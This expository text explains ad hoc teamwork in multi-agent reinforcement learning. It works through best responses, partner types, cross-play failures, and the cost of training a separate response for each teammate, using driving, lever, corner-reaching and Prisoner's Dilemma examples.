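# The cost of training a separate best response for every teammate, and the case for generalising by type

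## Partners, best responses and types

Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of building an agent that can cooperate with partners it has never met, without any prior agreement. The partners may be programs, robots or people. In principle, a designer could train a separate response for each partner and let the agent use whichever one fits the partner it is facing. This section introduces the terms needed to explain why that plan takes so much training and what researchers do instead. They come from game theory and from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. An example of two drivers on a narrow road illustrates most of them.

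The drivers are coming towards each other, and each must keep to the left or to the right. If both choose the same rule, they pass. If they choose different rules, they crash. Score a safe pass as 1 and a crash as 0:

| | Partner keeps left | Partner keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| Driver keeps left | 1 | 0 |
| Driver keeps right | 0 | 1 |

The philosopher David Lewis built his 1969 account of convention on coordination problems, and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) sets out his central game with the same payoffs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, driving on the right in the United States is a convention, while eating and sleeping are regularities but not conventions. Driving on the left would have served equally well. However, a driver who has practised only with people who keep left does perfectly until they meet someone who keeps right.

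In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) simulated ten agents moving around a grid, each seeing only its own surroundings. An agent received a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and −5 for hitting another agent. The researchers trained 20 separate groups. Some learned to drive on the left and others on the right, though the task favoured neither side. When the researchers put one agent among nine from a group with the opposite habit, that agent's reward fell.

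### Policies, returns and best responses

A *policy* is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, for every situation. For a driver, "keep left", "keep left seven times in ten" and "keep to whichever side the other driver used last time" are all policies. Agents often see only part of what is going on, so Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, let a policy depend on the agent's whole local history, which is everything it has observed and done so far.

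In the cooperative tasks at issue here, all agents receive the same *reward* after each step. The *return* is the sum of these rewards over a whole episode, usually with later rewards counting for less, and the *expected return* is its average over everything random in the task and in the policies. Call the one agent under the designer's control the *ego agent*, write q for its policy and p for its partner's, and let r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on be the rewards at successive steps. Then

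R(q, p) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where E stands for the average and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one.

A *best response* to p is a policy that earns the highest expected return with p:

BR(p) = the policies q that maximise R(q, p).

Suppose the partner keeps left with probability 0.7. An ego agent that keeps left with probability x passes safely with probability 0.7x + 0.3(1 − x), which is 0.3 + 0.4x. This is largest when x is 1, so the best response is to keep left every time, which gives a safe pass with probability 0.7. Copying the partner's 70/30 habit would lower that to 0.58. Keeping left every time is also the best response to any other partner who keeps left more than half the time. If the partner keeps left exactly half the time, every policy does equally well, which is why BR(p)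 is in general a set of policies.

Once the partner's policy is fixed, finding a best response is a single-agent learning problem. At each step the ego agent acts, the partner's policy produces an action, the world changes, and the ego agent receives an observation and a reward. The ego agent can therefore treat the partner as part of the environment and use an ordinary single-agent algorithm. If the partner remembers past events, the environment has hidden state, and the ego agent may need to remember them too. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010), in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, treat this as the simplest case, in which the agent learns the teammate's fixed strategy and then plays the best response. They warn that the analysis becomes intricate once the teammate also adapts.

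Researchers cannot compute an exact best response for large tasks, so they train a policy to approximate one. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for this research, trains each policy with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm against one frozen teammate. Its developers then test every trained policy with every teammate and use the best score for each teammate as their estimate of what is achievable. These policies can still fall short of a best response, since agents trained with many partners sometimes beat the estimate. The developers attribute this to transfer from other partners and to some teammates being hard to learn from alone.

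### Why agents that train together can fail apart

*Self-play*, in which an agent learns by playing with copies of itself, has produced superhuman players of chess and Go. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) explain in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that optimal policies in two-player games of pure conflict are interchangeable, so it does not matter which one training finds. In a cooperative game it can matter a great deal. Suppose two copies are learning which side of the road to drive on. Early in training, chance tips both slightly towards one side. Keeping to that side then earns more reward, which tips them further. Soon each copy is a best response to the other, so neither can do better by switching sides alone. A second training run may settle on the other side.

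*Cross-play* exposes the difference by pairing agents that did not train together. For two drivers A₁ and A₂ from one run, and B₁ and B₂ from another, Wolski and colleagues average the two mixed pairings:

cross-play score = ½ [ R(A₁, B₂) + R(B₁, A₂) ]

In the driving game, every run scores 1 in self-play, while a cross-play pair scores 1 if both runs settled on the same side and 0 otherwise. A large gap between the average self-play and cross-play scores means that the agents depend on arbitrary conventions.

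Agents can score far lower with unfamiliar partners than with the partners they trained with. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, measured this gap in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and must rely on limited hints. Out of a maximum of 25, their self-play agents averaged 23.97 with their training partners and 2.52 with agents from other runs, some of which had different network designs. One agent would hint a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner from another run would take the hint as a cue to play its second card.

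Those figures are from 2020, and the low cross-play score has since proved avoidable. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, first reproduced the problem in four-player Hanabi, where their agents scored 24.59 in self-play and 0.31 in cross-play. They then raised the entropy bonus, a training term that rewards agents for keeping their choices random, and removed the randomness after training. Cross-play rose to 24.10, while self-play fell by about a quarter of a point. In Yokai, another cooperative game, the same method closed the gap only when the bonus was so high that the agents could no longer learn to play well. New methods still take the original failure as their starting point, including the one in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026).

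Agents that can talk to each other can still use conflicting conventions. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave each of two language-model agents half of a maze and asked them to agree on a route. In one exchange, one agent gave positions as row then column, while its partner used column then row. The start was at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5), which are the same in either order, so the mismatch was not immediately clear. Both agents ran on the same model, so this was not strictly cross-play. Nearly all of the 32 models tested, none newer than 2025, did worse in pairs than alone.

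### Ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination

Stone and colleagues posed ad hoc teamwork as a formal challenge in 2010. Their test replaces a random member of a competent team with the candidate agent and records the team's score, repeating this over many teams and tasks. It evaluates only that agent, which has to do well with whatever team it joins.

Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, list the usual assumptions:

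- The ego agent has had no chance to train with its teammates or settle roles with them. It may know something about them in advance, as a footballer in a pick-up game might notice that a stranger is fast.
- The designer controls only the ego agent. It can influence its teammates by what it does, but it cannot rewrite their policies.
- All the agents share a common objective.

The last of these allows teammates to have private aims too, as long as they do not conflict with the common one. Most papers leave out private aims, as *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) observes, and use a single reward for everyone. The definition of R(q, p) above also uses a single reward.

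*Zero-shot coordination* is closely related to ad hoc teamwork, but researchers distinguish the two differently. Mirsky and colleagues call it the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all agents have identical rewards. Treutlein and colleagues emphasise where the partners come from. In zero-shot coordination, separate designers agree on a general approach to training, train their agents independently, and expect them to work together when they first meet. Each partner is therefore built to work with unfamiliar agents. In ad hoc teamwork, a teammate may be any agent, including one trained by self-play that behaves very unusually.

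A game from Hu and colleagues shows how much the best response depends on the partner. Two players each pull one of ten levers. They score 1 if they both choose the same one of nine levers, 0.9 if they both choose the tenth, and 0 if their choices differ. The nine better levers have no labels that the players could use to agree on one. Under zero-shot coordination, both should pull the 0.9 lever, since it is the only one that stands out. But if the partner is a self-play agent that settled at random on one of the nine, the 0.9 lever scores 0, and the best choice is to guess among the nine, for an average of about 0.11.

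If the players meet only once, the ego agent can do no better than guess. Over ten rounds, if it can see its partner's lever and the partner sticks to it, the ego agent can guess in the first round and match in the other nine, for an average total of about 9.1. Hu and colleagues similarly note that work on ad hoc teamwork usually lets an agent learn about its partner during play, whereas pure zero-shot coordination leaves no time for that.

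Their own algorithm, other-play, trains an agent with partners that see the game under random relabellings, so conventions based on arbitrary labels no longer raise its score. Adding it raised the Hanabi agents' cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. Cross-play tests usually pair different runs of the same code, which might overstate how well an algorithm works for independent designers. Wolski and colleagues checked this using 11 competent implementations of other-play in Yokai. The average score was 4.89 between runs of the same implementation and 4.85 between different ones. The small difference supports the usual test, though only for one algorithm in one game.

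### Types, instances, specialists and generalists

An ego agent that can watch its partner may not need to learn very much. Lerer and Peysakhovich gave an agent in training 20 observed actions from the group it was about to join, two for each of the ten drivers, and this was enough to guide its training towards the group's side of the road. An agent trained only to copy those 20 actions drove poorly. The agent could therefore use the sample to identify which kind of group it was joining, even though the sample was far too small to learn driving from.

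A *type* is a description of behaviour that stands for many partners, all of whom get the same response. An *instance* is one particular partner belonging to a type. For example, a particular driver who keeps left and brakes late is an instance of the type "keeps left". In the methods that Mirsky and colleagues survey, each type is a complete hypothetical policy, and the ego agent assumes that a new teammate follows one of them. *Controlling Type Confounding in Ad Hoc Teamwork with Instance-wise Teammate Feedback Rectification* (Xing, Gu and colleagues, 2023) uses the word for a group of similar instances, which is the sense used here. In both senses, the ego agent has to work out the type from what it observes, commonly by updating probabilities over the candidates.

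A *specialist* is a policy trained as the best response to one partner or one type. Stone and colleagues described something like a set of specialists when they compared a capable ad hoc agent to a toolbox, where each tool suits a class of teammates and the agent has a method for telling which class is present. A *generalist* is a single policy trained to do well with many partners. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) describes training with a diverse population of teammates as a dominant method in the field.

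Suppose 60 per cent of drivers keep left and 40 per cent keep right. A generalist that meets each driver once, with no warning of which side they use, does best by keeping left, and passes safely 60 per cent of the time. Two specialists, one for each side, would always pass safely if there were a reliable way to tell which was needed. But if a generalist meets the same driver repeatedly, it can adapt after one encounter by following the single policy "start on the left, then use whichever side the other driver used". "Generalist" and "specialist" describe what a policy is trained for, and one network may well contain several responses.

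Type-based work assumes that partners of the same type share a best response, an assumption Xing and colleagues state explicitly. In the notation above, for each type there is some policy q that belongs to BR(p) for every partner p of that type. If this holds, a response trained with a few partners of a type will also suit others of that type that the ego agent has never met, so the designer does not need to train a separate response for each partner.

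Partners who behave similarly do not always share a best response. A driver who keeps left 51 per cent of the time is hard to distinguish from one who does so 49 per cent of the time, even with a long record of their driving, yet the best response is to keep left with the first and right with the second. A driver who keeps left 99 per cent of the time behaves very differently from the 51 per cent driver, but the best response to both is to keep left. Mistaking the 49 per cent driver for the 51 per cent driver does little harm, since keeping left instead of right loses only two safe passes in a hundred. The loss would be far greater in a task where small differences in a partner's behaviour have large effects on the return.

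## Why one trained response per partner does not scale

An ego agent with a specialist for every partner could always play a best response. A designer who wanted to build and use such a collection would face four separate costs:

- Computing each response, which means running a learning algorithm until the policy is good enough.
- Collecting play with each partner, so that the algorithm has something to learn from.
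- Storing the responses.
- Recognising which partner is present, so that the agent can choose the right response.

The designer deals with the first three once per partner, but the fourth comes up again whenever the agent meets a partner it cannot identify in advance.

### The size of each cost

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports training times for Overcooked, a cooking game in which two players share a small kitchen. An ordinary self-play policy took 1 hour 33 minutes on average to train for 30 million steps on RTX 3090 graphics processors. A best response to a single partner may need fewer steps. *JaxAHT* allows 10 million, which would take about half an hour at the same speed. One hour per response is therefore a reasonable round figure for a small game. Harder games need much more training, and self-play in full Hanabi typically takes about a billion steps.

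Each training step is a step of play with a partner. If the partner is a program that the designer can copy, these steps take only computing time, but a person has to play them in real time. For *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), researchers recorded 60,000 steps of people playing Overcooked together across five kitchens. A best response that needs 10 million steps would take more than 160 times as much play, all with the same person. The researchers instead used half of the recordings to train a program that imitates people, which an agent could then practise with. This saves human time, but the agent learns a best response to the imitation, including any mistakes in it.

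Starting from a policy that already plays well does not remove the problem. In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2025) took a policy trained with many partners and had it play 50 games in a row with each of a set of new partners. When the policy kept learning during these games, its average score across five kitchens was 56.3, compared with 56.2 without the extra learning, and the score showed no clear upward trend. The researchers note that adapting a policy this way often takes thousands or even millions of games.

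Storage is a minor constraint by comparison. Rahman, Cui and Stone (2023) used policy networks with about 131,000 weights between their hidden layers for one grid task in *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*. At four bytes per weight, each network takes up about half a megabyte, so a million would take up about half a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk.

An agent loses points while it works out which partner it has. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Hammond, Craggs and colleagues, 2024) uses a two-round version of Hu and colleagues' lever game, in which a match on any of the ten levers scores 1. Each partner always pulls one particular lever, so an agent that knew its partner would score 2. An agent trained with five such partners averaged 1.2 with them, with 0.2 from guessing in the first round and 1 from matching in the second. It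 lost the other 0.8 points because it did not know its partner at the start.

Recognising a partner can take much longer in a richer game. In Overcooked, the agent that Wang and colleagues built to adapt to new partners kept improving for the first 15 games. When they switched its partner without warning, it needed up to six games to recover. *ConventionPlay* (2026) points out that a single policy for many partners also has to adapt during play, so it may score less with a given partner than a specialist would.

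Fast simulators mainly lower the first of the four costs. *JaxMARL* (2023) is a software library that speeds up games and training by running many copies in parallel. JaxAHT builds on it, and its developers trained one method about five times faster than with older software. When they ran 300 copies of that method together on one graphics processor, the estimated speedup was 95 times, which helps a designer who wants many separate responses. Fast simulators also make it quicker to collect play with a partner that runs inside the simulator. They do not speed up human play or make policies smaller, and the agent still has to watch a new partner before recognising it.

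### How many partners there could be

Suppose a partner can be in any of S situations, or *states*, and has A possible actions in each. The simplest kind of policy is *deterministic* and *memoryless*, meaning it gives one fixed action for each state, whatever happened before. Each state's action can be chosen independently in A ways, so there are A^S such policies, the count given in *On the Complexity of Policy Iteration* (2013). With 10 states and 4 actions, that makes 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576. Training a response to each of them at one hour apiece would take about 120 years on one machine.

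An hour per response is more than a task this small needs, since a computer could solve it exactly almost at once. But tasks that do take an hour have far more than ten states, and with four actions, each extra state multiplies the number of policies by four. A simulator 95 times faster would cut the 120 years to about 15 months, but adding four states would multiply the work by 256 and more than cancel the gain.

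There are far more possible partners when partners can remember the past. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, counts the deterministic policies of an agent that acts on everything it has observed so far. Such a policy has to give an action for every possible sequence of observations. With two possible observations per step, there are 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 sequences over four steps, including the empty sequence at the start. If the agent has two actions to choose from, that gives 2¹⁵, or 32,768, policies. Over ten steps there are 1,023 sequences, and the number of policies has 308 digits.

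Some published counts are larger. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) includes the agent's own past actions in each sequence, which raises the total for the same four-step problem from 2¹⁵ to 2⁸⁵. *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* (2025) lists the same figure for a standard test problem called Tiger. Many of the 2⁸⁵ policies differ only in what the agent would do after an action it never takes. Two partners whose policies differ only in this way would behave identically, so 2¹⁵ is the better guide to how many partners behave differently.

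If partners can act at random, there are infinitely many possible partners. One driver may keep left with probability 0.7, another with 0.71 and a third with 0.705. Rahman and colleagues conclude that a designer cannot feasibly find a best response to every possible teammate.

Arbitrary conventions also increase the number of possible partners. Hammond and colleagues observe that even simple tasks often allow a very large number of equivalent conventions. In Hanabi, for example, the five colours are interchangeable under the rules and can be rearranged in 120 ways. A convention that treats each colour differently therefore has 120 versions, each equally good when all players use it.

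Larger teams raise the numbers again. Suppose an ego agent has three partners, each of which can be any of 10 kinds. If it matters which partner fills which position, there are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 possible teams. If it does not, there are 220: 120 with three different kinds, 90 with two partners alike and one different, and 10 with all three alike. Wang and colleagues faced combinations of this sort in a simulated football task, where for each pair of teammates they collected play from an attacker that was a best response to that pair.

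However, different teams do not always need different responses. In another task from *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, four agents start in the middle of a grid and score the most when they cover four separate goals. Three partners can take three of the goals in 24 ways. The ego agent only has to go to the goal that is left, so four responses are enough.

### When a separate response pays for itself

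No agent meets every possible partner, so the number of meetings matters more than the number of possible policies. Let n be the number of times the ego agent will meet a certain partner and c the cost of training a separate response for that partner. Let g be the gain per meeting, compared with the response that the agent would otherwise use. Over all the meetings the separate response adds n × g, so it pays only if

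n × g > c

Both sides have to be in the same units, so we must decide how many points of return an hour of training is worth. The cost c covers computation, storage and collecting play. Recognising the partner lowers g rather than adding to c, because the agent earns less until it works out who its partner is. If the training play has to come from the real partner, collecting it also uses up some of the n meetings.

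In an invented example, a warehouse robot works with 20 regular staff, 1,000 times each, and 9,980 visitors, three times each. Training a response for one person uses resources worth 500 points and adds 2 points per meeting, so it takes 250 meetings to recover them. The total gain is 2,000 points for each member of staff, four times the resources used, but only 6 for each visitor. Training a response for every visitor would use resources worth 4,990,000 points and gain 59,880.

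Xing and colleagues make this argument for ad hoc teamwork in general, citing a 2002 paper by Rovatsos and Wolf: most teammates appear only occasionally, so learning a best response for each one costs too much. Yet in the example, personal responses to the visitors would gain more in total than the responses to the staff, which gain only 40,000 points. If one response shared by all the visitors achieved half of what personal responses would, it would gain 29,940 points for a single training cost of 500. The same rule applies to a shared response, except that n counts the meetings with everyone who shares it. A shared response can therefore be worth training for partners who are each met too rarely to justify their own, provided that it suits them well enough.

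The rule also explains why researchers still train individual best responses for some purposes. *ZSC-Eval* (2023), a toolkit for testing how well agents cooperate with strangers, includes an approximate best response for its test partners. The set of partners is small, and researchers can reuse it for every new agent they test, so the number of meetings is high.

A larger budget does not solve the problem of a partner the agent has never met. A learning algorithm needs the partner's actions at every step, and nobody can supply them if the partner's policy is unknown. Rahman and colleagues point out that the ideal procedure, training with the partners the agent will later face, is impossible when those partners are unknown. The designer can only train with substitutes and hope that some behave like the real partner.

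In the lever game, Hammond and colleagues trained an agent with five partners, which covered only half of the ten levers. When they tested it with ten partners, one for each lever, its average score fell from 1.2 to 0.6. It still followed the five familiar partners in the second round, but it had not learned to follow a partner to any of the other levers. They then trained a new agent with the same five partners but relabelled the levers at random, so that the partners seemed to use all ten. This agent scored 1.1 in both training and testing, the highest expected score when the first round is a guess among ten levers.

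### A worked example with four partners

A payoff table published by Rahman and colleagues makes it possible to calculate what each extra response adds. In their task, called Weighted Cooperative Reaching, two agents cross a grid to its corners, and their shared score depends on which corners they reach. The letters A to D run clockwise from the top left:

| | Partner at A | Partner at B | Partner at C | Partner at D |
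|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego agent at A | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Ego agent at B | 0 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Ego agent at C | 6 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Ego agent at D | 6 | 6 | 0 | 8 |

Rahman and colleagues used the task to test an algorithm for choosing training partners. The figures below are calculated from a simpler version, in which each agent chooses a corner once, with no grid to cross. There are four equally likely partners, each of which always goes to its own corner. The first calculations assume that the ego agent knows which partner it is facing.

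With only one response, the best choice is to go to A every time, which averages (10 + 0 + 6 + 6) / 4 = 5.5. Going to B does equally well, while C and D average 5. With two responses, the best pair is A and B. The agent then scores 10 with each of the first two partners and 6 with each of the others, for an average of 8. The full results are:

| Number of responses | Best set | Average score | Gain from the last response |
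|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A or B | 5.5 | |
| 2 | A and B | 8 | 2.5 |
| 3 | A, B and either C or D | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | A, B, C and D | 9 | 0.5 |

Two responses achieve most of what four would. Suppose that training a response is worthwhile only if it gains at least 1,000 points. The second response gains that many in 400 games, but the third and fourth need 2,000 games each. Response C, for example, helps only with the partner who goes to C, where it raises the score from 6 to 8. At 2 points per meeting, it takes 500 meetings to gain 1,000 points, and this partner appears in a quarter of the games. If the same partner appeared in one game in a hundred, response C would need 50,000 games.

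The result also depends on how the designer groups the partners. Suppose the agent can tell only which of two groups its partner belongs to, and has one response for each group. If the groups are {A, C} and {B, D}, the best responses are A for the first and B for the second, and the average is 8, the same as for the best pair of responses in the table.

If the groups are {A, B} and {C, D}, the average is only 6. For the first group, going to A scores 10 with one partner and 0 with the other, an average of 5. Going to C or D scores 6 with both, so the best response to the group is a corner where neither partner goes. The same is true of the second group, where going to A or B scores 6 with both partners and going to C or D averages 4. The agent scores 6 in every game, barely more than the 5.5 it could average with one response for every partner.

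Only the payoffs show which grouping works, because nothing about the partners' positions makes this one look wrong. A designer might easily sort partners into those who go up (A and B, the top corners) and those who go down (C and D, the bottom corners). Sorting them into left and right instead gives the groups {A, D} and {B, C}, which average 8.

So far the agent has known its partner, or at least its partner's group, before choosing a corner. If it knows nothing and plays only once, extra responses are useless, and it can do no better than 5.5. Now suppose it plays ten rounds with the same partner and learns only the score after each one. Rahman and colleagues' agents were similarly limited, since the rewards at the end of each episode were the only useful clue to a teammate's policy.

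An agent with all four responses should go to A first. A score of 10 means the partner goes to A, and 0 means it goes to B. A score of 6 means it goes to C or D, so the agent should try C next, where a score of 8 or 0 shows which. Over ten rounds, this agent averages 84.5 points in total, against 90 if it knew its partner from the start. An agent with only responses A and B never needs to tell C from D, and it averages 77.5, against 80 if it knew its partner from the start. The two extra responses therefore add only 7 points when the agent has to identify its partner from the scores, compared with 10 when it already knows.

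Finally, a new partner might go to A 70 per cent of the time and to each of the other corners 10 per cent of the time. Going to A would then score an average of 0.7 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 6 + 0.1 × 6 = 8.2, compared with 5.6 for C or D and 2.2 for B. The best response is therefore the one the agent already has for the partner who always goes to A. The same response is best for the infinitely many partners who go to A more than a quarter of the time and divide the rest equally among the other corners. A specialist trained for any one of them would also go to A, so its training would bring no benefit, however many times the two met.

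## From modelling each individual to classifying it, 1996 to 2007

Much of the early work on grouping other agents dealt with games in which the players' interests partly conflict, so it usually calls the other agent an "opponent" instead of a "partner". *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems* (Powers, Shoham and Vu, 2007) uses "opponent" neutrally, for cooperative agents as well. Whether the other agent is competing or cooperating matters for some of the results.

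A common test was the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Chakraborty and Stone (2008), in *Online Multiagent Learning against Memory Bounded Adversaries*, use these payoffs, with the ego agent's first:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ego agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Ego agent defects | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

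In a single round, defecting earns the ego agent one point more than cooperating, whatever the opponent does. Over many rounds, the best response depends on how the opponent reacts. The strategy *Tit-for-Tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Against it, always defecting earns 4 points in the first round and 2 in each later round, while always cooperating earns 3 per round.

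### A separate model for each opponent

In 1996, David Carmel and Shaul Markovitch published a way to learn such reactions by inferring a finite automaton from the opponent's behaviour. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states. Each state has an action, and the other player's move determines the next state. Tit-for-Tat needs only two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting.

Once the ego agent has the automaton, it can plan a best response. It can keep Tit-for-Tat in the cooperating state and earn 3 per round, keep it in the defecting state and earn 2, or switch it back and forth and earn 4 and 1 in turn, an average of 2.5. In a long game, the best choice is to keep cooperating.

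Getting the model is harder, because the ego agent sees only the states that its own moves lead to. An agent that always cooperates with Tit-for-Tat never finds out that Tit-for-Tat would retaliate if it defected. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2016), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, note that Carmel and Markovitch later studied how best to explore, in a 1999 paper that treated automata as types. The idea of types goes back to the economist John Harsanyi.

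Exploring can do lasting damage. A player using the *grim trigger* strategy cooperates until the other player defects once, and then defects forever. Before that first defection, it behaves exactly like a player who always cooperates. A learner can tell them apart only by defecting, which permanently ends cooperation with the grim trigger player. Chakraborty and Stone conclude that no learner can play optimally against both unless it can start again.

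It would help to know whether players who always cooperate are more common than players who use grim trigger. In a long game, cooperating earns 3 per round against either, while constant defection earns 4 against the player who always cooperates but only about 2 against grim trigger. Defecting therefore earns more on average if more than half of the players who look like this always cooperate. An agent that treats every opponent as a new problem cannot use that information, however many opponents it has already met.

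### Classes in an open system

Rovatsos and Wolf's 2002 paper was about large open systems, where many different agents come and go. Later teamwork researchers cite it for the cost of learning each individual. Rovatsos and Wolf proposed "social complexity reduction", meaning that the ego agent should generalise from individuals and look for suitable classes of opponent. Their method, ADHOC, was named before the ad hoc teamwork challenge of 2010 and is for opponents in games, but Mirsky and colleagues include the paper in their survey of teamwork research.

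ADHOC is one application of a broader design called InFFrA, described in *An approach to the analysis and design of multiagent systems* (2002). InFFrA agents record and organise their experience of past interactions so that they can use it strategically in later ones. The paper's test case is opponent classification.

An agent can classify an opponent by checking which known class best predicts its moves. Suppose the agent knows three classes: players who always cooperate, players who always defect, and Tit-for-Tat players. Over four rounds, the agent cooperates, defects, cooperates and cooperates. Its opponent cooperates twice, defects and then cooperates again. Tit-for-Tat predicts all four of the opponent's moves, "always cooperate" predicts three, and "always defect" predicts one. The agent therefore treats the opponent as a Tit-for-Tat player and cooperates from then on. If the agent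 had never defected, Tit-for-Tat and "always cooperate" would have fitted equally well.

A real opponent may not fit any class exactly, so the designer has to decide how poor a fit justifies a new class. If the agent creates classes too readily, it ends up with nearly one per individual and saves little. If it creates too few, opponents who need different responses end up in the same class.

Rovatsos, Weiß and Wolf (2003), in *Multiagent Learning for Open Systems*, tested ADHOC extensively in iterated games and judged it adequate there, but they also found limits in its performance and called for improvements to its methods. Gaudesi, Piccolo and colleagues (2016), in *Exploiting Evolutionary Modeling to Prevail in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Tournaments*, report that classification became popular among designers of Prisoner's Dilemma players in the 2000s. Their own player, however, returned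 to building a model of each opponent from scratch. That may well be practical in a game with two actions and four outcomes per round.

The break-even rule for a shared response also applies to teams, because it does not depend on whether the players' interests conflict.

But the Prisoner's Dilemma is a poor test of whether an agent can find the classes that a team needs. Powers and colleagues point out that defecting is the best response to every opponent who ignores what the other player does. The classes therefore only have to separate opponents by how they react. On the narrow road, a driver who always keeps left and one who always keeps right call for opposite responses, though neither reacts to anything. An agent there has to recognise arbitrary conventions, which the Prisoner's Dilemma does not test.

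If both players received the sum of their payoffs, there would be little need to classify partners in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player would get 6 when both cooperate, 5 when one does and 4 when neither does. Cooperating would add a point in every round, so it would be the best response to any partner who did not punish it.

A teammate that shares the ego agent's reward also has nothing to gain from being misclassified, although its behaviour may still be hard to interpret. An opponent might gain by passing for a grim trigger player, since this would discourage the ego agent from defecting.

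### Prepared classes and playbooks in robot soccer

A designer can also define the classes before play begins. Riley and Veloso (2000), in *On Behavior Classification in Adversarial Environments*, did this for simulated robot soccer, where a program had to assign the current adversary to one of these classes. They used a windowing technique to extract simple features from the play, and they stressed that an agent does better the sooner it responds to a new situation.

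Classifying an attacker more accurately takes longer. Suppose one class of attacker goes left 70 per cent of the time and another goes right 70 per cent of the time. A classification based on a single run is correct 70 per cent of the time. Using the majority direction raises this to 84 per cent with five runs and 92 per cent with 11. But the defender has to face those 11 runs without knowing which response to use.

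With predefined classes, the agent does not have to learn a new response during the match. However, a designer still has to choose the classes and prepare a strategy for each, and an opponent who fits none of them well may get an unsuitable response. In *Behavior Acquisition and Classification* (2000), Riley and Veloso reduced the designer's work by organising past observations into behaviour classes, though this required records of earlier play. The agents could then use the most effective strategy against the class that the current adversary resembled. Their later work, *Recognizing Probabilistic Opponent Movement Models*, used a recognition method that could pick the closest model after few observations.

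Bowling and McCracken (2005), in *Coordination and Adaptation in Impromptu Teams*, studied teammates rather than opponents. In their setting, a single agent joins an unknown robot soccer team whose members each have their own skills, strategies and ways of coordinating, with no common organisation imposed on them.

Their agent chose from a *playbook*, a set of plans for a whole team. *Plays as Effective Multiagent Plans* (2004) had introduced playbooks for a robot soccer team called CMDragons, which came to select successful plays more often. Albrecht and colleagues compare plays to types, except that a play describes the behaviour of a complete team. A play gives each agent a role and specifies when the play can start and should end. For example, one play might start when the team wins the ball near the opponent's goal, with one robot taking the ball forward and another moving into space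 for a pass. A newcomer that predicts a teammate will take the ball forward can move into space.

The newcomer could not just follow its teammates' plan, because its playbook differed from theirs. Bowling and McCracken proposed two techniques, one adaptive and one predictive. *Cooperating with Unknown Teammates in Robot Soccer* (2014) describes their agent as evaluating each play over a large number of games and predicting which roles its teammates would adopt. Bowling and McCracken reported "some encouraging success" in robot soccer and also proposed baselines for judging such teams.

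Planning for a whole team avoids preparing a response to every combination of teammates, since a few plays might serve many combinations. But the designer still has to write the playbook, and evaluating the plays takes many games. A newcomer that will play only one match with a team has no time for that evaluation, so it would have to predict roles or rely on what it had learned from similar teams.

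### A target class and a safe fallback

Any set of classes will leave some opponents out. Powers and colleagues explain why no algorithm can promise a best response to everyone: if an opponent can act differently after every possible history, its past behaviour may reveal nothing about its future. They therefore let the designer choose a target class and set a lower standard for everyone else. For two players, an algorithm must meet three conditions after an initial period of exploration:

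- *Targeted optimality*: against an opponent in the target class, its average payoff is within a small margin, ε, of what a best response would earn.
- *Auto-compatibility*: when it plays with a copy of itself, no other outcome would make one player better off without making the other worse off.
- *Safety*: against any opponent at all, its average payoff is within ε of its *security value*.

The security value is the most that the ego agent can guarantee itself. With q for the ego agent's policy and p for its opponent's, as before, it is

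SV = max over q of ( min over p of R(q, p) )

where R now stands for the average payoff per round. On the narrow road, the security value is 0.5, which a driver can guarantee by choosing a side at random.

In the four-corner game, the ego agent can guarantee an average of about 5.33 points, whichever corner its partner chooses, by going to A or B with probability 1/3 each and to C or D with probability 1/6 each. Going to A every time averages slightly more, 5.5, with four equally likely partners, but scores 0 with the one who goes to B. Randomising averages about 0.17 points less per game but removes the risk of scoring 0 in every game. It still earns far less than the 8 or 10 points that a best response would earn.

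This standard is pessimistic for a team because it assumes that the partner does whatever is worst for the ego agent, which a partner with the same reward has no reason to do on purpose. In games of conflict, however, an opponent can exploit a fallback. Powers and colleagues give the example of Chicken, in which each player either dares or yields and the worst outcome is for both to dare. A player who knows that its opponent will insist on its security value can dare every time, forcing the opponent to yield. A teammate who exploited a fallback in a similar way would gain only if the whole team gained.

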